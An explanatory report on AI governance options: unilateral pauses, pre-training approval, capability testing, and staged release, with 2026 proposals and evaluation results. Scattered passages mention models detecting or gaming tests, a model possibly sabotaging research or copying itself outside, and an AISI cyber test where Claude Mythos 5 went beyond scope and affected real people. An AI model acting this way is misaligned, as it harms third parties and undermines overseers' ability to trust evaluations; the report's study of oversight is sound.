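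How much safety improves when one developer stops alone depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe (again an invented figure). Their combined yearly risk is 9.6%, and it falls to 7.8% if one stops. Anthropic argues that the remaining four might become more dangerous without a careful competitor, for example if that competitor's safety research had been helping them. Each one's risk would have to rise from 2% to about 2.5% to cancel the benefit. A pause by the developer with the most capable models would remove a larger share of the danger, and it might also persuade others to stop. Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases where stopping would not give the lead to a less careful developer: when it is clearly ahead, and when every rival with comparably capable models has strong safeguards that Anthropic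 has yet to match.

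## Approval before training

When one company pauses, its competitors can carry on. A government could hold back every developer under its laws by requiring permission for large training runs, which is called pre-training approval. The regulator would have to decide using only the developer's plans and whatever the developer has learned from earlier models, whereas a regulator approving a release can examine the finished model.

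*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which firms must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether they may go on to the next activity, such as selling a product. A duty to notify the government or publish test results gives the regulator no such veto. The veto also improves testing, because a firm that needs permission runs more tests than it otherwise would, and a firm that will need permission again for its next product has a reason to behave well now.

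A drug company needs clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before starting human trials, and supports its application with results from animals. The nearest equivalent in AI would be permission for a large training run based on evidence from smaller ones. But chemists can study the drug directly before the FDA decides, while the AI model would not exist yet.

### What the regulator would have to decide

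A developer could describe the planned compute, data and algorithms, which would show how the run compares with earlier ones. It could train several smaller models in the same way, test them and extrapolate from the results. It could also submit a safety plan stating who will have access to the weights, when staff will test the model during training, and which results would make them stop training.

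The regulator would have to estimate the most dangerous model that the run could plausibly produce, and decide whether the developer's protections are good enough for it. It would also have to decide what its approval covers, because developers keep improving models after pretraining. Approval to pretrain GPT-4o would have been a poor guide to the risks of o1, which OpenAI probably built from it. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for some modifications after pretraining, and for operating the large data centres where developers train and store such models.

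### The argument for acting so early

The case for approval before training has four premises.

1. A model can do serious harm during training or inside the company, before any release.
2. Nobody can undo some of that harm.
3. The plans for a training run predict the finished model well enough to pick out the risky runs.
4. A regulator can judge the evidence.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and toys, but that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or a model with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. In 2026, Anthropic held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which suggests that it takes these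 dangers seriously.

These dangers begin at different times, though. Misuse by employees and most kinds of sabotage can happen only once the company starts using the model, so a check between training and internal use would come early enough to prevent them. Only theft and misbehaviour during training require a check before training starts. METR recommended earlier testing, better forecasting, stronger security, internal monitoring and disclosure, but it did not recommend a licence.

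METR argues that training is much less reversible than deployment for developers without strong security. A developer can end misuse by outsiders by taking a model offline, but someone can still steal the weights. The developer could prevent this by deleting them, so strictly only the theft is irreversible, though few companies would willingly delete their best model. METR's claim doesn't cover a developer that builds strong security before training starts.

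### Predicting a model from its plans

Before training, a regulator would have to predict a model's loss from planned compute, its abilities from its loss, and its harms from its abilities. The developer knows the planned compute fairly well, and scaling laws give a reasonable estimate of the loss. Estimates of abilities and harms are much worse, as GPT-4.5 and o3 showed.

Tests on smaller models can help if they score each step of a dangerous task as well as the whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. In this invented example, three small models of increasing size get each step right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, so they complete the task 0.1%, 0.6% and 2.8% of the time. A planned model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it 35% of the time. A regulator who saw only the completion rates would probably expect little danger, but one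 who saw the scores for each step could extrapolate the steady rise. Such tests can prevent some surprises, but only if someone identifies the dangerous task and its steps beforehand and the small models get the same post-training as the large one.

Even a fairly good forecast produces many mistaken refusals when dangerous runs are rare. Suppose 50 runs a year need approval and two of them would produce a dangerous model. If the forecast flags 80% of the dangerous runs and 20% of the harmless ones, the regulator refuses an average of 1.6 dangerous runs and 9.6 harmless ones a year. Six out of seven refusals are mistakes, and a dangerous run still gets through about every two and a half years. For half the refusals to be correct, the forecast would have to flag only about 3% of the harmless runs while still flagging 80% of the dangerous ones.

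Supporters can reasonably answer that six needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one catastrophe, especially if developers can reapply with better security. They should worry more that the regulator cannot learn from its refusals, a problem it shares with a regulator enforcing a compute ban.

Approving a run in stages would reduce this problem. The regulator could permit the first part of a run, have evaluators test a saved copy of the model, and then decide whether training may continue. Each forecast would cover a shorter stretch, and evaluators could correct it after the next test. Staged approval relies much more on observation than a single decision does. It works least well when a model's abilities jump between tests, as they can during reinforcement learning.

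Plans are also better evidence that a run is safe than that it is dangerous. The regulator can quickly approve a run that uses familiar methods and less effective compute than a model testers have already found harmless. But approval is meant mainly for runs that set new compute records, and these have no comparable tested model.

Forecasts matter less if approval before training depends on the developer's protections instead of the model's expected abilities. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. During the delay it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO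 Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though that count does not measure how serious they were.

To justify the delay, Anthropic only had to expect the next model to be at least as worth stealing as the current one. That was a very safe forecast, and it didn't require knowing what the next model would be able to do. A regulator could apply the same reasoning by requiring a fixed security standard before any frontier training run. The drawback is that developers of harmless frontier models would have to meet the standard too.

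### Judging the evidence

Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators have advantages an AI regulator would lack. Drug regulators know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials are large enough to show how often those harms occur. Patients take the same molecule that the company tested. Hospitals, funders and insurers make secret trials and sales difficult.

A frontier model can change after approval, because customers fine-tune it or connect it to other software. The companies that deploy it may not know enough about it to test it properly. The worst harms have never happened, so nobody can calculate how often they occur. Testers also tend to test for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that supervisors ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model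 may also learn in training to behave well during tests.

Staffing is another difficulty. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, one of the most intensive outside assessments of a developer so far, used the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff. A regulator hiring quickly would recruit many people from the companies it oversees, since few others have the experience. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that testing methods also lag behind the models.

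Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for AI approval may not exist yet but could develop. Large training runs use so much computing power that cloud providers can detect them, and high costs may keep the number of developers manageable. Drug regulation also developed gradually. Under its 1906 law, the US government could only inspect most drugs and remove them from the market. It gained the power to review drugs before sale in the 1930s and began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Reporting requirements for AI could build up similar knowledge. But they concede that this gradual approach is flawed when the danger is catastrophic, because the first severe failure may create conditions that are hard to escape.

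### The current proposals

Over 2026, support has shifted towards letting governments block AI earlier. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic circulated a narrow bill in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

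On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined much stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) summarises the details in the newsletter series *AI*. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess risks whenever they started training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security dangers. The government could block training runs as well as releases, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

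An agency would also set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up. In September, Amodei also suggested limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer. Parekh calls this approach "close to a license to train", since the agency could act even when no risk is imminent.

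The agency could apply a capability threshold to training in two ways. It could predict whether the next model will cross the threshold, which has all the difficulties of forecasting. Or it could test the latest finished model and, if that model has crossed the threshold without adequate safeguards, refuse to approve the next training run until the safeguards are ready. The second method assumes only that the next model will be at least as capable as the last.

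Amodei's outline also includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build its successor. The wait starts when the model is finished, so nobody has to forecast its abilities before training. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the capability level he has in mind. Waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

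The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much stricter. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had working rules and a review process. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). People who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. The pause would stop all advanced training runs instead of picking out the risky ones, so it depends less on forecasting each model's capabilities and more on a broad judgment that continuing is too dangerous.

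The existing US federal review is voluntary and takes place after training. Developers may submit a model up to 30 days before release, according to Masnick (2026), a hostile critic of the scheme.

| Proposal or scheme | What the government could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Training and release of frontier models without adequate safeguards; early use of new models to build their successors | An essay, not a bill |
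| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently; advanced development until the new agency is ready; later, unapproved deployment | Introduced in September; not passed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use that poses an imminent, very large risk | Anthropic said in October that it would revise the draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Release of unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |
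| Voluntary federal review | Nothing, since developers can decline to take part | White House briefed companies in August and did not plan to publish the framework |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws, whereas Amodei wants federal law to let states go further in most areas. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Stricter rules will have better prospects when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but President Trump has resisted calls for greater oversight and could veto a bill. The Sanders and Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

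### What approval would cost

Approval would slow progress. If a company releases a new model every six months and approval adds 90 days to each cycle, it would release a third fewer models over the same period. The public would wait longer for the benefits, which could be large. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, suggests that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but still argues for slowing down so that safety work can keep up. The regulator could avoid some of the delay by reviewing an application while the developer prepares its data and runs small experiments.

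Approval could also protect established companies, which can absorb its costs more easily. Limiting it to frontier models spares most start-ups but still makes it harder for a newcomer to catch up. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms, so the concentration that worries critics might also make oversight practical. Supporters have to accept some concentration or fund help with compliance.

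Rules can also target the wrong danger. Anthropic's draft bill covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. If a law limits the regulator to those dangers, it could approve a training run that produces a model dangerous in some other way. Letting the regulator update its list would help, and so would strong security for model weights, which makes theft harder whatever the thief plans to do with the model.

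An approval requirement might lead developers to move their work to countries with looser rules, or let companies already there overtake them. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. If approval slowed American progress by a third and Chinese laboratories kept their pace, a six-month lead would disappear in 18 months and a twelve-month lead in three years. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason, and wants tighter export controls alongside any slowdown. Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

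The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring, because Europe moved towards the stricter American standards instead of America relaxing its own to compete. But this shift took decades, and a country that delays a drug mostly harms its own patients, while a dangerous model trained abroad could harm people anywhere.

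## Testing a model after it is trained

Testers can measure a trained model's abilities directly, by giving it the tasks they worry it could do and counting how often it succeeds. They don't have to predict those abilities from the plans for its training run. Even if the model is much more capable than its developer forecast, the tests still measure its actual abilities, and the developer can add safeguards or hold back the release.

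Testing works much less well when the surprise is about which abilities matter. If nobody thinks to test a model on chemistry, its knowledge of chemistry stays hidden until a user finds it. Results also depend on the instructions, tools, number of attempts and amount of computation that testers give the model. Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing may mean only that the testers did not bring it out. Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

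### Gains that arrive after the test

Testers often examine a model that is weaker than the systems people later build around it. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call the difference "non-model gains" and attribute it to more computation, better software and restricted assets.

Testers limit computation because it costs money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran some models 15 times on a simulated network attack with a budget of 10 million tokens, but only five times with 100 million. An attacker can keep trying after testers stop. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, testers who run it ten times have a 60% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who runs it 100 times has a 99% chance of at least one. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can tell which one worked,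 and they overstate the danger if a failed attempt alerts the victim.

Some attackers could spend much more than testers do. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the extra computation sometimes costs as much as a small training run. Goemans and colleagues point out that an attacker might also spend a large budget on an open-weight model, avoiding a closed model's safeguards.

Better software around a model can matter as much. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), Liu and colleagues kept a frontier model fixed, changed only the software that ran it, and saw pass rates vary about fourfold. With a difference that large, a model that scores 15% in its developer's setup could score 60% in someone else's. Goemans and colleagues think that most add-ons change little, but that elaborate systems with many tools gain more as the underlying model improves. Such systems are cheap compared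 with training, and once someone publishes the design, anyone can copy it. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built one around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a spying campaign.

Most testers cannot obtain restricted assets such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws and unpublished data on dangerous pathogens. A developer can test a model with a national security agency, but each asset is so specific that the results don't generalise much. Tests therefore understate what a few organisations, mainly governments, could do with the model, though the missing assets don't make the tests less accurate about what an ordinary criminal could do.

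Critics can argue that the underlying model still sets the limit, since the most impressive systems, including Google's Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues answer that even if the highest achievable ability does not rise, cheaper ways to gain dangerous abilities let more people have them. If so, testing the underlying model still shows roughly how capable it is, but the safety buffer has to cover whatever abilities outsiders will add, as well as growth between tests.

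### AISI's hardest network

A test can also lose its value within months. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's simulated networks at the time had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

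AISI then built harder cyber tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted weakness, so a model had to find a way in that the designers had not intended. This kind of test needs less foresight because the designers specify the outcome but not the route to it.

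AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model usage, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the result does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. Switching off safeguards makes sense in a test of ability, because the developer needs to know what someone could do after stealing the model or getting round its safeguards.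 GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without safeguards or defenders and failed, so the gap between the models shows progress more reliably than the perfect scores show danger to a real company.

The same step between models looks smaller on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. FrontierCyber is a set of tasks on real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench covers whole attacks from planning to completion.

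| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra showed a transformative improvement, a rough doubling or no improvement, depending on the test. Zero Energy happened to be too hard for one model but not the other, while the elite tasks were too hard for both. Both models also did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so human judgments of difficulty are an unreliable guide to how difficult a task will be for a model.

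Test designers also need a forecast. At 3.6 months per doubling, the length of tasks that models complete grows 2.6-fold in the five months it took to build the Zero Energy network. A network that is suitably hard when work begins may be too easy by the time it is ready. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". If a model breaks into it now, testers learn that the model is at least roughly as capable as GPT-6 Astra at such attacks, but not how much more capable. The two models that have succeeded differ on this test only in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra 2.8 times as fast and 2.6 times cheaper than GPT-6 Astra.

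AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber ability, the highest level in the company's if-then policy. OpenAI says a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes fairly close to testing that directly, so it is more useful for the policy than a quiz about computer security.

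### When a model is safe because it is weak

Developers also use capability tests to argue that a model could not do much harm even if it tried. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, applies this argument to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods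 would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous doesn't hold for long, because someone has to show it again for each more capable model. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale. Safeguards also become outdated, but a good one can protect against models with a wide range of abilities.

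As models improve, it also gets harder to show what they cannot do, and when test tasks are too easy for a model, testers have to rely on forecasts. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that it probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

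### What testing costs

Running the model costs much less than building the test. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000, while Zero Energy took months of specialist work. AISI will need a harder network to measure the next models. Tests can also do harm. In an AISI test of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice but no longer is.

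Outside testers depend on the developer for access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that they can often only send a model questions and read its answers, with days rather than weeks to test it and little information they can verify. The paper proposes three levels of access. The highest would let testers examine a model's internal workings, which would suit models that make a sudden jump in ability or whose release depends on the results. But each additional person with deep access increases the risk that the weights or trade secrets could leak.

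Secrecy makes test results harder to use. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, and some of it was hard to describe without revealing the secret. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might escape human control, so researchers cannot develop standards while the evidence stays private. Companies have reason to withhold results that would help competitors or attackers, but then outsiders have to trust the tester's judgment.

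Testing can also delay a release. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Amodei counts delaying Claude Mythos among Anthropic's commercially costly safety measures. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI put off a release in August, citing a safety review. For a company that releases a model every six months, three weeks of testing takes up about 12% of the cycle, assuming none of it overlaps with other work.

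False reassurance could do much more harm. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, a test catches seven of them, and safeguards prevent 90% of the harm (all invented figures). If developers protect only the seven models that the test flags, the three it misses do their full harm and the other seven do a tenth of theirs, which equals the harm from 3.7 unprotected dangerous models. If developers protect all 100, the total is 1. Relying on the test saves the cost of protecting 93 models but allows nearly four times as much harm. Developers should apply cheap safeguards to every frontier model whatever the tests find, and use test results to decide on the expensive ones.

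### Testing against an attacker's budget

Nobody can establish the most a model could ever do, because someone may always find a better setup. Goemans and colleagues report that developers increasingly ask instead what an attacker with given resources and time could get out of the model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) takes this approach by fixing the attacker's computing budget, separating computation used to improve the system beforehand from computation used during an attack, and ruling out outside help. With a fixed budget, testers know when they can stop, and a regulator can check whether two developers tested equally hard.

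Someone still has to predict who the attackers will be and what they can afford. Test results at a fixed budget can also change with the next model. A $300 limit would not have covered GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy but would cover GPT-6.2 Astra's. A standard that rules out outside help also does not account for governments that would combine the model with their own experts and secret data.

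A budget may not cover everything users can get a model to do, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing deployed models as new ways of improving them appear. Repeating a test costs much less than building one, but developers have to keep watching for new methods.

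## Releasing a model in stages

Users will try things that no tester thought of, and a staged release lets a developer learn from a small group of users before giving access to more.

### What each stage can reveal

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges AI systems by how much access outsiders have, from those only the developer can use to those whose every component is public. A frontier model can pass through up to five stages along that range, though many never reach the last.

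| Stage | What it can reveal that the one before could not | What the developer must judge before moving on | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves in long, real work, which tests only imitate | Whether outsiders could do harm with it that staff would not | Switch it off |
| Selected testers | Weaknesses that the developer's staff did not look for | Whether the safeguards hold against skilled people trying to break them | End the testers' access |
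| Limited customers | What people use it for in ordinary work, and what gets in their way | How much harm a larger, less carefully chosen group would do | Close accounts, with some disruption |
| General access | Rare harms, determined misuse, and effects of very many people using it at once | Whether society could cope with the model if it had no safeguards | Withdraw it, with a lot of disruption |
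| Downloadable weights | What people build once they can retrain it and remove its safeguards | Nothing, since no stage follows | None |

If n people have used a model and none of them has come to serious harm or caused it, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of such cases is below about 3/n. After a clean trial with 10,000 users, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, so opening the model to 100,000 people could bring about 30 serious cases. After a clean trial of any size, a tenfold expansion risks about 30 cases and a thousandfold expansion about 3,000. The developer can therefore choose the size of the next stage by deciding how many cases would be bearable.

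The rule doesn't require a forecast of what the harm will be, but it depends on someone noticing any harm during the trial and on a single case not being a disaster. It also depends on the new users resembling the old ones, which is doubtful when the developer vetted the first group and anyone can join the next.

### GPT-2

OpenAI started the practice in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it worried people would misuse. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Anyone could download each version, so each stage released a more capable model rather than giving more people access. OpenAI could not recall a version after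 publishing it.

OpenAI also gave four universities and research centres early access to the full model. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to catch 99.9% or more. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse.

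For the last step, OpenAI compared neighbouring versions. It wrote that the small gain in credibility over the 774-million version made it more inclined to release the largest one. A developer using this rule can approve a series of small steps that add up to a large one. Credibility rose 0.84 points from the May version to the November version, more than four times the gain from the last step.

Critics mocked the caution. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) followed its title with "It's out now". A more serious problem was that OpenAI did not control the technique. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large as OpenAI's biggest. Other organisations released larger models before November, and OpenAI completed its schedule mainly to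 give the field an example of a full staged release.

The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the caution was worthwhile, because a harmless model released all at once would not have been misused either. Even so, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar approaches within months, and Solaiman found that after GPT-2, developers more often closed or limited access to language models.

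### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had stronger reasons for caution in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, so it gave early access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, to let them repair their code first.

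Anthropic had made broader access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 2 June, it admitted about 150 more organisations and wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general release. It called making them both strong and precise a major challenge.

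A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public by giving up much of the precision. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 would pass questions on cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic offered vetted users the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

Anthropic later added a stage between vetted and general access. From August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but could not give the model their own instructions. In October the company sorted security professionals into three tiers of access. Releasing a model task by task lets a developer spread the benefits of an ability before giving more people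 direct access to it, provided the developer can tell helpful tasks from harmful ones.

### How many flaws people fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Outsiders can't follow most of the partners' work on their own products, but Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its own scans of open-source software. The dashboard showed these counts on 2 November.

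| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reviewed the public ledger behind the dashboard and found fewer fixes. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), in German, explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every patch that maintainers have published, whether or not they answered the report, while Garrity's 217 includes only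 ledger entries with the status "fixed". It adds that neither figure includes repairs that partners make quietly to their own software. The share of reported flaws with a fix is therefore 12% on Anthropic's count and 4% on Garrity's.

The choice of count matters even more for the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. The dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629 over the same eight weeks, so repairs had not stalled. But reports grew much faster than repairs, and the ledger's stock of reported, unfixed flaws more than doubled, from 2,096 to 4,866.

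Models find possible software vulnerabilities faster than people can check them. Anthropic said in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Maintainers have received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found that 19 of 34 reports described no vulnerability. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% of the same flaws that way.

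Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that he credits to Anthropic, and doubts that the danger was as great as the company suggested. The low number is consistent with his view, but also with the staged release having worked, because its purpose was to repair flaws before attackers used them. The early stage revealed a problem that tests of the model could not have shown. Finding flaws had become easy, but checking and fixing them had not, and some maintainers were asking Anthropic to slow down.

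### When a regulator sets the size of the trial

In both cases the developer chose the first group and decided when to expand it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask when a regulator should decide instead, using an economic model with two periods, one developer and many identical households. Everyone who uses the AI benefits, but each user also adds to a harm of unknown size that affects everyone. In the first period the developer can sell to a limited number of people, and this beta test may reveal the size of the harm. In the second period the AI is either released to everyone or withdrawn.

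Let N be the population, k the number of testers that guarantees an answer, and a (between 0 and 1) a measure of how quickly smaller trials become informative. A trial with m testers gives an answer with probability (m/k)^a. If releasing the AI to everyone at once looks too risky, the best trial size, up to a maximum of k, is

m = k × (a × R × N / k)^(1/(1 − a)).

R is the expected benefit per person of deciding later with better information, divided by the expected net loss from each tester now, with a weight for how much the future counts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that N is a million, k is 100,000 and a is one half. If R is 0.1, the regulator should choose 25,000 testers, which gives a 50% chance of revealing the harm. If R is 0.2, it should choose 100,000, which makes revealing the harm certain.

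The developer's R is too high for two reasons. The developer counts only the harm it suffers itself, as one member of the population, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are at least as optimistic about the risk as everyone else. Without intervention, a developer therefore exposes too many people in the trial, or skips the trial and releases the AI to everyone.

Economists usually recommend a tax in such cases, so that whoever causes a harm pays for it. A tax on actual damage works if the developer and society agree about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so the tax doesn't restrain it enough. The regulator could instead charge for the expected damage in advance and add a correction for the developer's optimism. But the regulator can't observe what a developer believes, and developers would pay less by pretending to be worried.

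A single tax rate per user can still produce the right final decision, because the regulator can set it at zero for a beneficial AI and high enough to take all the revenue from a harmful one. But it fails during the trial, because developers with different beliefs respond to the same rate with trials of different sizes. A cap on the number of testers avoids this problem. Every developer in the model wants to sell at least as many licences as the regulator thinks wise, so they all sell exactly the permitted number. The regulator then uses the results to approve full release or order a withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues concede that a tax could achieve the same result if it jumped sharply and took away the revenue of any developer that departed from the right trial size, but such a tax would effectively be a cap.

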